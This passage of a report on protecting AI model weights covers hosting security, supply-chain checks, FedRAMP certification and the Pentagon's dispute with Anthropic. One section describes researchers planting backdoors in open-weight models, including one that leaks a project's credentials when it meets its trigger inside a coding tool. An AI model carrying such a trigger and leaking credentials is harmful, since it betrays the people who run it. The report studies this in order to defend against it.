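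The standard inherits every physical weakness of the underlying hardware, and OPAQUE doesn't claim otherwise. These weaknesses matter more here because the developer wants to keep the customer out, and the customer's staff control the room.

RAND proposes a secure inference data center, a building designed from the start to run finished models at SL5. It would divide the system into strictly separated parts and connect them through data diodes, devices that physically allow data to travel in only one direction. An attacker who gets a message in through a diode can't use that diode to bring anything out. The model's answers still have to leave the system, so the outgoing path needs its own checks and a limit on how much data it can carry.

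RAND would also strip each component down to the features it needs, and use formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs that a design behaves as specified, for the most sensitive parts. The software has to stay fixed because engineers would need to repeat some of the proofs after every update, whereas commercial serving software changes constantly. The bank and the civilian agency would pay more for a service that is updated less often, and neither needs protection from a $1 billion operation.

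The example developer should choose the standard cloud for all three customers and decline the contractor's request for its own copy until someone has tested the Weight Custody Manifest on real hardware. If its next model can automate AI research, the developer will need something closer to RAND's design.

### Copying the model through its answers

A competitor can copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights. It sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to answer the same way. This is called distillation, and Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites fear of it as one reason leading developers don't publish even their older models.

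Encryption and attestation don't prevent distillation, because the copier uses the service as any customer would. Limits on outgoing data don't help much either. One billion tokens of answers, at about four bytes each, come to 4 GB, or 0.4 percent of the weights in the example. Even RAND's suggested SL4 limit of 5 percent a year would allow 12.5 billion tokens a year.

The copier gets an imitation, which will probably be weaker than the original on anything the copier's questions didn't cover, and it has to pay for the training. For a rival with plenty of computing power, that may still be cheaper and safer than trying to steal the weights from a data center.

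The defenses against distillation are mostly commercial. A developer can verify customers' identities, limit how much each one may request, and look for groups of accounts whose combined requests systematically cover every subject. It can also withhold the model's reasoning text, which saves bandwidth and denies a copier a detailed record of how the model reached its answers. These measures mainly slow distillation, because a patient copier can still look like a busy customer.

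Privacy makes copying harder to detect. The German bank may want a guarantee that nobody outside can read its questions, and confidential computing can help provide one. In NVIDIA's reference architecture for running closed models on a customer's premises, the customer controls which operational data anybody may log or keep. A developer that agrees to this may have no records to search for signs of copying. A reasonable compromise is for the bank to let the developer see how many requests and tokens each account uses, but not the text.

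In a managed service, the cloud provider may hold those records, so the hosting contract has to give the developer access to them or make the provider responsible for monitoring them. Developers also want to share information with one another, because a copier that loses its account with one company can open one with another. According to the Manhattan Institute, developers are asking Congress for protection from antitrust law so they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The institute would grant it only to companies that commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a regular schedule.

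## Checking hardware, software, staff and owners in the supply chain

The controls on weights in storage and in use work only if the equipment is genuine and the people who maintain it are trustworthy. If a server arrives with altered firmware, an attacker may be able to reach the weights without logging in. In the running example, the provider buys most of the equipment, so it has to check the suppliers, and the developer has to confirm that the provider does this.

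NIST's main guide to this work is *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022), usually called SP 800-161. It accompanies SP 800-53's supply-chain controls, whose codes begin with SR. Thiergart and colleagues adopt much of this guidance unchanged in their SL5 draft and add requirements for AI accelerators.

### Listing suppliers by the harm they could do

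The provider starts with the supplier inventory described in control SR-13, which has an entry for each direct supplier that could pose a security risk. Each entry lists the contract, the product, the system that uses it and a rating of how critical it is. Sorting suppliers by spending, as purchasing departments usually do, gives the wrong order here. For example, the company that destroys old drives handles disks that once held weights, even though it may cost less than the office furniture.

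| Supplier in the example | What it could do to the weights | Check before signing | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU maker | Ship chips whose memory isolation fails | Test a sample | Match each chip's identity to the maker's shipping list |
| Writer of the remote-console firmware | Give an attacker control of every server | Find out who can sign an update | Try each update on one isolated server |
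| Frankfurt landlord | Let strangers reach the machines | Review its owners and its contract with the guards | Visit without notice |
| Drive-disposal company | Resell drives that still hold readable data | Watch it destroy a batch | Match serial numbers |
| Furniture supplier | Almost nothing | Ordinary purchasing checks | None |

The SR-13 inventory covers only direct suppliers. The firmware writer often sells to the server maker rather than to the provider, in which case the inventory would omit it, even though it could do more damage than almost any supplier listed. Thiergart and colleagues want checks to extend to fourth- and fifth-party suppliers. A provider could do this for the few parts that can read the weights or control a server, but not for every part.

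### Assessing suppliers before buying

Under control SR-6, the provider reviews a supplier's security, ownership and ability to assess its own suppliers. In December 2025, NIST released a fillable questionnaire for scoping these assessments. A questionnaire is a reasonable start, but careless and careful suppliers can give the same answers, so the provider should also ask for evidence that is harder to invent, such as the record of the last time the supplier rejected a delivery.

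The purchase contract has to state the security features the provider needs. For accelerators, these include the protections that the SL5 draft finds missing from current chips, so the provider has to raise them with the chip maker long before ordering.

Control SR-3(1) recommends buying from several suppliers, which limits the damage if one of them fails. This is practical for network equipment but difficult for AI accelerators, since few companies make good ones. Thiergart and colleagues accept this and ask for other protections where buyers have no choice of supplier.

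### Passing duties down

Control SR-3(3) extends flow-down to direct contractors' subcontracts. Flow-down often fails because the wording gets vaguer with each contract. For example, the developer's contract with the provider might require a second person to be present whenever a server is open. The provider's contract with its repair company might require only "appropriate supervision", and the repair company's contract with a freelance technician might omit supervision. An assessor should therefore read the contract furthest from the developer.

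Deadlines also add up. If the firmware writer, the server maker and the provider each have 72 hours to pass on a warning, the developer may learn of a break-in nine days after the firmware writer did. The developer should set a total time limit first and then divide it among the companies, or require the most critical suppliers to warn it directly.

### Inspecting deliveries

Thiergart and colleagues propose that the buyer test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests should confirm that the host computer can't read the chip's protected memory, that the chip produces valid attestation, and that it rejects unsigned firmware.

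Testing a sample is much better at finding widespread problems than rare ones. The example's 20 servers hold 160 GPUs. If a design flaw affects all of them, testing one is enough. A random sample of 16 has about an 83 percent chance of including at least one tampered GPU if 16 have been tampered with, but only a 10 percent chance if one has. A spy would probably tamper with only one. Even if the sample includes a tampered GPU, the test has to recognize the tampering. The buyer also has to pick the sample itself, because a dishonest supplier would offer its best chips.

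To detect a single swapped chip, the provider should check the identity of all 160 chips against a list that the manufacturer sends separately. It should also build its inventory from that list. If it records whatever arrives instead, the developer's key service will later treat a swapped chip as approved.

Identity checks won't catch a chip that somebody altered in the factory. The SL5 draft therefore calls for chip makers to use tamper protection during design, manufacturing and assembly, since a backdoor in the silicon can bypass every other control. Buyers can X-ray parts, analyze their materials and test them electrically, but these methods are expensive and may miss a small change. The US government's Trusted Foundry program, which vets chip factories, is open only to private companies working on a government contract.

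Providers also have to keep inspecting hardware after installation. NIST lists changes in packaging, specifications or factory location among the reasons to inspect again. Providers should inspect a server returned from an outside repair shop as they would a new one, but they are more likely to forget to do so because they already own it.

### American rules that bind a provider

SP 800-161 is guidance, and it binds a cloud provider only through a contract. Several American laws go further and ban particular suppliers.

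| Rule | What triggers it | What the provider must keep out |
|---|---|---|
| Section 889 of the 2019 defense law | A contract with a federal agency | Listed Chinese telecom equipment, even in systems that do no government work |
| Exclusion order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | An order naming a supplier or product, applied through the contract | The named product, in work under that contract |
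| Section 1532 of the fiscal 2026 defense law | Sales to the Pentagon, or work as its contractor | AI from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer and other covered companies |
| Section 6604 of the same law | Work on intelligence agencies' systems | DeepSeek and its successors |

Section 889 is the broadest in that it also covers equipment a provider uses outside its government work. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* describes it as a ban on covered telecommunications equipment and services, particularly those associated with Huawei. Agencies may not buy the equipment or contract with a company that uses it as a substantial or essential part of any system. A provider could therefore lose the civilian agency's business because of a Huawei switch in one of its commercial data centers, even if that building never handles government data.

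Exclusion orders are narrower but can appear suddenly. They apply to companies through two standard contract clauses, FAR 52.204-29 and 52.204-30. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), these clauses may require a contractor to find out where it uses the named product in government work, directly or indirectly, report that use and stop it. A provider without a good inventory would first have to ask every team whether it uses the product.

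Section 1532 bans some foreign AI from the Pentagon's systems, and WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* explains that contractors may not use it either. The ban covers AI from companies that are based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or are under unmitigated control or influence from those countries. It also covers AI from companies on certain US government lists and, according to Freshfields, may cover AI that High Flyer supported or indirectly owns 20 percent of. If High Flyer owned half of a holding company that owned 40 percent of a model developer, it would indirectly own 20 percent of the developer, but the developer's list of shareholders wouldn't mention High Flyer.

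The defense secretary can waive the ban case by case for certain purposes. *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists these as research, training, evaluation and some national security activities, such as counterterrorism. Freshfields expects that contractors will have to certify that they comply. A false certification could lead to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from companies that deceive it.

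The same law requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states, including through the supply chain. Section 1513 requires a separate security framework for AI that the Pentagon buys. The Frankfurt site must also meet European rules on suppliers.

### Vetting people

In the example, 340 people who work for the provider or the landlord can reach the servers. The SL5 draft would assign every position one of five sensitivity levels, based on what the person in it can reach, and base the vetting on that level.

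Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modeled on the one for US government clearances. At the top two levels, investigators also interview the person and people who know them. Staff at the third level must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the fourth they also give notice of travel, and at the fifth they accept restrictions that apply after they leave. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, and whenever somebody moves to a more sensitive job. Only people at the top level may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and even they may not be there alone.

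Private vetting relies on what people disclose and what a company can lawfully look up, so a well-prepared spy may pass. Repeated screening is more useful for spotting honest employees who have run into debt or other trouble since they were hired, if someone reviews the results. An assessor should ask how many people failed screening or lost access last year. If none of several thousand did, the screening is probably a formality.

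Vetting also has to cover people who never enter the building. Under control SA-21, a buyer can demand a list of everyone who may work on a critical component and evidence of their screening. The provider could require this of the company that writes its remote-console firmware.

### Remote maintenance from abroad

The news organization ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. These engineers had no direct access. They gave instructions to American "digital escorts" with security clearances, who entered the commands. According to ProPublica, many escorts knew far less about the technology than the engineers they supervised and couldn't tell whether a command was harmful.

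A cleared person typed commands that an uncleared person had written, so the arrangement kept foreigners out of the system only formally. A supervisor is a useful control only if they understand the work and can refuse it. An assessor can test this by asking an engineer to submit a harmless script that does something other than what its description states, and the control has failed if the supervisor runs it.

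Microsoft announced within days that it would stop using engineers in China for this work. In September 2025 the Pentagon barred its cloud vendors from using staff based in China on its systems and told the vendors to keep records of maintenance by other foreign engineers. Congress then used the fiscal 2026 defense law to ban people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from accessing the Pentagon's cloud, directly or indirectly.

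Those rules protect Pentagon systems, but in the example the same weights also run in Frankfurt for a German bank. The provider could obey every rule in Virginia and still let a support team in a banned country repair the Frankfurt servers. The developer's contract should therefore apply one rule to every machine that holds the weights. The rule should restrict the countries from which people may work on those machines, because a government can pressure people and offices in its territory. It should cover people who write commands as well as those who type them.

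### Foreign ownership

A supplier's owners can change its behavior without changing its technology. NIST calls this problem "foreign ownership, control or influence" and includes it in reviews under SR-6. The problem extends beyond owners, since a lender, a dominant customer or a government that licenses the business may have more influence than a shareholder with 10 percent.

Suppose an investment fund backed by a foreign state buys 30 percent of the Frankfurt landlord two years into the lease. The guards, locks and certificate stay the same, but the fund may now appoint a director, who could ask for the building plans or favor a new maintenance company. A provider that checked the owners only when it signed the lease might learn of the sale only from the news. The lease should require notice before a sale and let the provider refuse new owners access to plans, visitor records and staff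 lists. The provider also needs the right to leave, although moving eight servers holding weights would take time and create new risks.

### Where a model came from

Models have a supply chain too. Before loading a model, a provider should be able to verify who made it and whether anyone has changed it since.

A digital signature lets a server check that a file of model weights came from the developer and has not been changed. The developer computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of the 1 TB file and signs it with a private key. Each server computes the hash again and checks the signature before loading the file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so the check fails. A hash without a signature gives weaker protection, because an attacker who can replace the file on a website can often replace the hash beside it.

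A signature doesn't show that a model is safe, since a developer can sign a model with a hidden flaw. But testing can't replace a signature. In a paper described by Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior", because tests show how a file behaves, not what it is. They recommend recording any unsigned model as an open risk.

A bill of materials lists what went into a product. For a hosted model, it should include the base model, the main training data, each later modification and the software that serves it, with exact versions and hashes. When somebody discloses a flaw in a component, the provider can search the list for that component. These lists go out of date quickly, so an assessor should pick a running server and compare what is installed on it with the list.

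A provider should also check the file format of each model and accept only formats that store numbers without any code. Developers have often distributed models in Pickle, a format that can run a program as soon as somebody opens the file.

### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They had started by questioning Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anysphere released a model called Composer 2 in March and disclosed only later that it was built on Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If Anysphere had provided a bill of materials with the model, customers would have known this from the start.

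The chairmen want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* notes that federal civilian agencies already exclude DeepSeek under a Homeland Security order. The chairmen argue that American dependence on these models serves a Chinese strategy, and that ordinary security evaluations may miss dangerous functions as the models improve.

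Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls the security part of this case "a bit handwavy". He argues that any AI system may contain risks that are hard to detect, so companies should take precautions wherever a model was made. He cites DoorDash, which told the committees that it treats the models' outputs as untrusted, checks files against hashes and allows only secure formats. Uren worries more about American companies losing the market. In August, 60 percent of American requests through the model-routing service OpenRouter, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token.

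The chairmen are right that evaluations can miss a backdoor. The security company ProjectDiscovery planted one in an open-weight Alibaba model, using a public dataset and a rented GPU. When the model ran inside a coding tool and encountered its trigger, it disclosed the project's credentials. The researchers thought that almost nothing companies run today would detect the backdoor. In a separate experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02 percent of a model's parameters.

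However, these experiments don't show that any Chinese developer has planted a backdoor. Outsiders added the backdoors cheaply, and they could do the same to an American model before reposting it. A signature check would stop that, but a ban by country wouldn't. A ban would help only against a developer that hides something in its own signed release. That fear is reasonable if a hostile government can command the company, and more so for Pentagon systems than for a restaurant-delivery service.

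The most direct danger to the example's weights comes from the provider's own tools. If an administrator with access to the management plane uses a coding assistant with a backdoor, the assistant could leak the credentials that control the servers. The provider should therefore add the AI tools its administrators use to its supplier inventory, and rate each tool by what those administrators can access.

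### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, an American company, a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. This is the best-known use of American supply-chain law against an AI company.

The dispute began over contract terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

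*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes in detail a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, set out its reasons. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during a military operation and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also objected that Anthropic wanted a say in operational decisions, had questioned one use of Claude during active operations and had become hostile in the press. In a November CNBC interview, reprinted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he gave the simpler reason that military suppliers build weapons and can't depend on a supplier that forbids such work. The uses he mentioned, battlefield management and weapons development, go well beyond the two restrictions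 in the court record.

Anthropic answered that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also gave evidence that it can't see, change or shut down a model running on Pentagon systems, and that cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new version before using it. The designation came even though the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and Claude had received FedRAMP High authorization in June 2025.

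The two courts applied different definitions.

| | Northern District of California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct at the end of the definition | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Does it require bad intent? | Yes | No |
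| Was the designation retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Anthropic won | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that the law concerns covert sabotage, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. By then the government had backed away from its claim about secret access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand and never seriously considered milder measures. She pointed out that Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal.

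The D.C. Circuit majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates its product by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They accepted the Pentagon's wish for a clean break instead of a slow review of each system. They also saw the dispute as a failed negotiation rather than retaliation, because the Pentagon had kept working with Anthropic through years of public advocacy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and warning that the government could now designate any contractor whose lawful terms it dislikes, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit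 Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

The courts disagree less about the statutes than the outcomes suggest, since the D.C. judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. They disagree mainly about the government's motive. The remaining technical concern is what Anthropic might train into a future version, a risk that applies equally to every other company that supplies the Pentagon with a model. Testing each new version before it replaces the old one reduces that risk, though the backdoor experiments show that tests can miss problems.

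Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18. Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The September decision stands until the court acts.

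### What a designation means for the host

Read literally, Hegseth's announcement would have forced any cloud provider with military contracts to stop hosting Claude for everyone. The government later conceded that no law authorized that requirement. The surviving order is narrower and covers products used "as part of the performance of the contract". Suppose the Pentagon designated the example's developer in the same way.

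| Use of the model | Effect of the designation | What the provider should do |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor's work for the Pentagon | Banned where the contract contains the clause | End access by the deadline and keep proof |
| The contractor's payroll software | Unclear | Leave the contractor to get a written answer from the Pentagon |
| The civilian agency's letters | Outside a Pentagon order | Watch for a separate order |
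| The German bank | None | Keep serving it |
| The provider's engineers, who use the model to write code for its Pentagon cloud | Possibly banned | List every such tool and get legal advice |

The last use is the easiest to overlook because the provider thinks of itself as the model's host, not its user. National Law Review expects some contractors to remove Anthropic's products entirely rather than work out which uses the order covers, so a host may lose more business than the order requires.

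Removing a designated company's products can endanger its model weights, even if they were well protected before. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. A provider working to such a deadline may shut down a defense service but forget to erase the weights from the servers that ran it. Those servers would still hold the full 1 TB file, with nobody patching or monitoring them. The hosting contract should require the provider to erase these copies on the day the service ends and leave other customers' copies in place.

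The D.C. Circuit's reasoning also creates a problem for the arrangement of keys in the example. National Law Review points out that the government could treat a supplier's ability to cut off service for nonpayment as a supply-chain risk. The developer has a similar power, since no server can restart without approval from its key service. That protects the weights from the provider, but a Pentagon customer may see it as a way for a private company to shut down the system during a war.

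The developer could reduce the conflict by giving the keys for defense work to an independent custodian. The custodian would refuse a key only if a server failed attestation or a named official agreed to the refusal. The developer would lose some control over those copies of the weights, so it should do this only for servers whose rooms, staff and owners it has already checked.

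## Getting certified for US civilian and defence use

Before the civilian agency in the example sends its letters to the model, it will expect the service to have a FedRAMP certification, and one of the agency's officials must authorize the use. FedRAMP changed how it grants certifications in June 2026, when it published a single rulebook, the Consolidated Rules for 2026. Companies have been able to adopt the new rules since July 4. The rules become mandatory on January 1, 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Important Dates for the Consolidated Rules for 2026*, though some parts have their own dates.

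FedRAMP also now calls its finding a "certification" instead of an "authorization". FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that far too many people wrongly thought "authorization" meant the whole government had accepted the risk.

### Who applies, and by which route

FedRAMP certifies cloud services, and the example contains two: the provider's infrastructure and the developer's model, which runs on it. FedRAMP calls both applicants "providers" in its rules, so anyone who copies the rules into a hosting contract should replace that word with the relevant company's name.

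An applicant chooses between two types of certification. Rev5, named after the fifth revision of NIST's SP 800-53, is the older type.

| | 20x | Rev5 |
|---|---|---|
| Meant for | Services built on infrastructure that FedRAMP has already certified | Services whose owner runs the infrastructure |
| Main evidence | Measured results | Documented plans and controls |
| Sponsoring agency | Not needed | Usually needed |
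| Full certifications open in December 2026 | Classes A, B and C | Classes B, C and D |
| Last day for new applications | None announced | June 11, 2027 |

The developer rents its servers, so 20x suits it if FedRAMP has certified the underlying infrastructure. The provider needs Rev5, which FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Type* describes as currently the only option for services that run their own infrastructure. Leasing a building doesn't change this, because a company responsible for physical servers in somebody else's building still counts as self-hosted under the definitions proposed in FedRAMP's *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D*.

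The provider therefore has to get certified first, and its route, Rev5, is about to close. Before the provider can apply, a sponsoring agency must finish its own review and send FedRAMP a signed authorization letter. The provider can do little to speed up the agency. FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Path* describes two temporary exceptions for companies without a sponsor. They cover only Classes B and C, and only companies that lost a sponsor or completed certain assessments between January 2025 and March 2026.

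FedRAMP plans to open 20x to self-hosted services in its 2027 rules. It had meant to publish a draft of those rules in February, but in November it revised its plans for this phase of work. If the new route opens late, a provider that misses the June deadline could be unable to apply for months. A provider that gets its Rev5 certification in time can keep it until at least December 31, 2028, unless FedRAMP receives other orders.

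### Choosing a class

FedRAMP certifications come in four classes, based on how much evidence a company promises to give its federal customers and how often. FedRAMP warns that classes are "not aligned to how secure a cloud service offering is". It adds that some companies with excellent security pay only for Class A or B because they want to keep their government prices close to their commercial ones.

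| Class | Nearest old label | FedRAMP presumes it adequate for | Independent assessment | Automated checks of each security indicator (20x) | Past results to supply (20x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | FedRAMP Ready | Pilots, testing and uses with negligible risk | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| B | Low | Most low-impact systems | Required | At least one, recommended | Recommended |
| C | Moderate | Most low- and moderate-impact systems | Required | At least two | Six months |
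| D | High | Most systems, but not classified ones | Required | At least four | 18 months |

FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class* advises most newcomers to start with Class A and pay for a higher class when customers need it. A company can apply for Class A with a SOC 2 Type 2 report from the past 12 months, but it must also explain how it meets FedRAMP's own rules. Once a federal customer uses the service, the company has 12 months to begin moving to a higher class, according to FedRAMP (2026).

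If the agency rates its letters as moderate, Class C is the sensible choice for both the infrastructure and the model service. However, RAND's list for SL4 includes compliance with FedRAMP High, whose nearest successor is Class D. An agency that writes routine letters has little reason to sponsor a Class D review, so the provider would need a more demanding federal customer to sponsor one before June. The developer should record FedRAMP High compliance as a missing SL4 item, though a higher class would mainly give it more evidence about the same data center.

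### Does the certification cover the weights?

One rule in FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), MAS-CSO-IIR, determines what a certification covers. An applicant must identify every "information resource" that is likely to handle federal customer data or to affect that data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The certification covers only those resources, which make up the certified service.

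Federal customer data means whatever an agency or its users upload, store or otherwise supply to the service. FedRAMP (2026) adds that the term "ONLY ever refers to data owned by federal agency customers". The developer owns the model weights, so they aren't federal customer data. The model's answers may not qualify either, because the service produces them. They fit the definition more clearly once an agency employee saves them in the service or pastes them into the next request.

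But the weights can still be an information resource, a term that covers staff, equipment, software and code. "Handling" data includes processing it. A model that drafts the agency's letters processes them, so the loaded weights are in scope, along with the server, the serving software and the people who maintain them.

Including the weights in the assessment's scope protects them only partly, because the assessment is meant to keep the agency's data safe. Altered weights could cause the model to corrupt or leak the agency's letters, so an assessor has good reason to check that the weights are genuine. The assessor has much less reason to check how hard the weights would be to copy, because the letters may be safe even if someone copies them unaltered.

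The secrecy of the weights does matter under the rule in two cases. If the developer trains a version of the model on the agency's letters, that version may repeat passages from them, and a thief who copied it could extract federal data. If an agency uploads a model it owns, the weights are ordinary federal customer data, and the certification protects them fully.

The example developer has 53 listed copies of its weights, and the rule treats them very differently.

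| Copies | Inside the scope? | Does the rule give a reason to prevent theft? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 serving copies in Virginia | Yes, since they process the agency's letters | Only indirectly |
| Eight serving copies in Frankfurt | No, unless the service can send agency requests there | No |
| One master copy | Probably, since a change to it would reach the serving copies | No, only to prevent tampering |
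| Two backups | Only if the developer would use them to restore the agency's service | No |
| 30 checkpoints | No | No |
| Any version trained on the agency's letters | Yes | Yes |

FedRAMP covers the developer's weights when they help to serve a federal agency or contain its data, not because the weights themselves are valuable. At least 38 of the 53 copies (the checkpoints and the Frankfurt copies) are normally outside its scope.

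Incident reporting has the same gap. Providers must report an incident to FedRAMP if it affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. An intruder who copies weights from the memory of a Virginia server could probably read the agency's letters there too, so the provider would have to report the theft. But if the intruder instead copies a checkpoint from a storage system the agency never uses, the whole model could be stolen without triggering a report.

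In August 2025, FedRAMP began giving priority to AI services that federal workers would use routinely. The conditions for priority listed in FedRAMP (2025) include a guarantee that information a model learns from a customer's data stays in that customer's environment unless the customer agrees otherwise, but none concerns theft of the developer's own weights.

The developer can still benefit somewhat from the rule, because most controls protect everything in a service, not just the federal part. If the agency's files and the developer's checkpoints share a certified storage service, the same login rules and logs apply to both. The developer should therefore ask the provider to keep the checkpoints in that service. FedRAMP says that since November its public Marketplace has listed the individual services each certification covers, so the developer can check the storage service by name.

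The provider could also describe its controls on other systems in a supplement to its application. FedRAMP requires a clear label on such material and doesn't certify the systems described in it. It would be misleading to call those systems "part of our FedRAMP package" in a sales document.

Applicants define the scope of their own assessment, and FedRAMP wants it narrow enough to avoid unnecessary review. A narrow scope is reasonable for an agency but risky for a model developer. For example, a provider might leave out a management network in Frankfurt because no federal data is stored there. If an administrator in Frankfurt can open a remote console on a server in Virginia, that network is likely to affect the agency's data and belongs in scope. An assessor can find out whether the connection is possible by trying to make it.

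The developer's own application must treat the provider as a third-party resource and describe how and why the developer uses it, and what the developer does to reduce the risk to the agency's data. A Marketplace tab lists each service's third-party resources and separates certified from uncertified ones, so an outsider can find out which host a certified model depends on.

### Recording the Key Security Indicators

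Under 20x, an applicant shows that it meets a list of short statements called Key Security Indicators. Two of them read in full as follows in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026):

- KSI-CMT-LMC: "Modifications to the cloud service offering are logged and monitored."
- KSI-SCR-MIT: "Potential supply chain risks are persistently identified, reviewed, and mitigated."

Some of the longer indicators are more directly relevant to weights. KSI-IAM-JIT requires a company to give each person and program the least access it needs, only when it needs it, based on role and attributes, and to keep reviewing how it grants that access. KSI-CNA-RNT requires the company to keep reviewing whether machines limit incoming and outgoing network traffic. KSI-SVC-ASM requires automated protection and regular replacement of digital keys, certificates and other secrets.

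The indicators are short because FedRAMP lets the company decide how to meet them and how to measure the result. The company explains its choices in a Security Decision Record, much of it machine-readable. For a Class C certification, the company needs at least two automated ways to check each indicator. In the example, the developer could check KSI-CNA-RNT by comparing the network's settings with an approved copy every hour and by attempting a forbidden transfer every night. The nightly attempt is better evidence because it would also detect a setting that looks right but doesn't work.

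A weak measure can satisfy the same indicator. The developer might report that 100 percent of its machines have a traffic rule, even if the rule allows 1 gigabit per second, which is fast enough to send out all the weights in a few hours. Anyone who relies on the record should find out what result would count as a failure and when that last happened.

The indicators also leave out some controls that matter for weights. KSI-IAM-JIT doesn't require two people to approve an export, and the NIST controls that FedRAMP lists beside it don't include dual authorization. FedRAMP did link KSI-CNA-RNT to NIST's control on preventing exfiltration in October 2026. That gives an assessor a good reason to ask about bulk transfers, though FedRAMP still sets no limit on them.

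FedRAMP doesn't accept a generative AI model's judgment as a factual record of a system's state. A company may use a model to search its logs, but it can't submit the model's conclusion that a server is secure in place of the server's settings.

Rev5 applicants work through SP 800-53 controls instead, and they now have more freedom too. FedRAMP used to fill in many of the blanks that NIST leaves in its controls, such as how often a company must do something, but it now expects companies to choose most of these values themselves. It also no longer assumes that all federal customer data is sensitive enough to need government-validated encryption, and asks companies to document where they use such encryption. A developer reading its provider's Rev5 package should therefore check the values the provider chose as well as the list of controls.

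### Assessment, certification and the agency's decision

An applicant for Class B or above must hire an independent assessor that FedRAMP recognizes. According to preview guidance from FedRAMP, assessors have to examine every applicable rule, test the applicant's explanations and report any disagreement plainly. They may suggest improvements, as long as they stay independent enough to challenge the applicant's claims.

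The application then goes through these steps, under rules that FedRAMP (2026) sets out:

1. The company gets a listing on the FedRAMP Marketplace.
2. The assessor completes its work no more than three months before the application. If an assessment is older than that, an assessor can update it by reviewing what has changed, unless it is more than nine months old.
3. The company checks its whole package again within seven days of submitting it.
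4. The company applies in its own name. FedRAMP used to let assessors submit applications, which caused confusion about who was responsible for the contents.
5. FedRAMP reviews the package as the final assessor and decides whether to certify the service.

If the example provider's assessor finishes in January 2027 and the sponsoring agency doesn't sign until May, the assessment will be out of date, and the provider will have to pay for an update with only weeks left before the Rev5 deadline. The provider should agree on a date with the agency before booking the assessor.

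The preview text of FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) requires an agency to complete its own authorization before using a certified service. The agency should rate its own system, read the certification package and decide what else it needs for its particular use. It should also write down which settings it controls and any extra safeguards.

An agency's contract can oblige a company to protect data beyond the federal customer data that FedRAMP covers, so this is the one point at which a federal official could ask about the weights as well as the letters. But an official who is responsible for letters has little reason to add a term about the weights, so the developer shouldn't count on it.

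### Staying certified

FedRAMP now calls the work after certification "ongoing certification", because many companies treated continuous monitoring as little more than a monthly scan for software flaws. A certified company publishes regular reports, has an independent assessment every year and keeps a security mailbox that FedRAMP tests. It also has to detect and deal with a wider range of weaknesses than before. The new vulnerability rules apply to 20x services from December 7, 2026, with a grace period until March 7, 2027.

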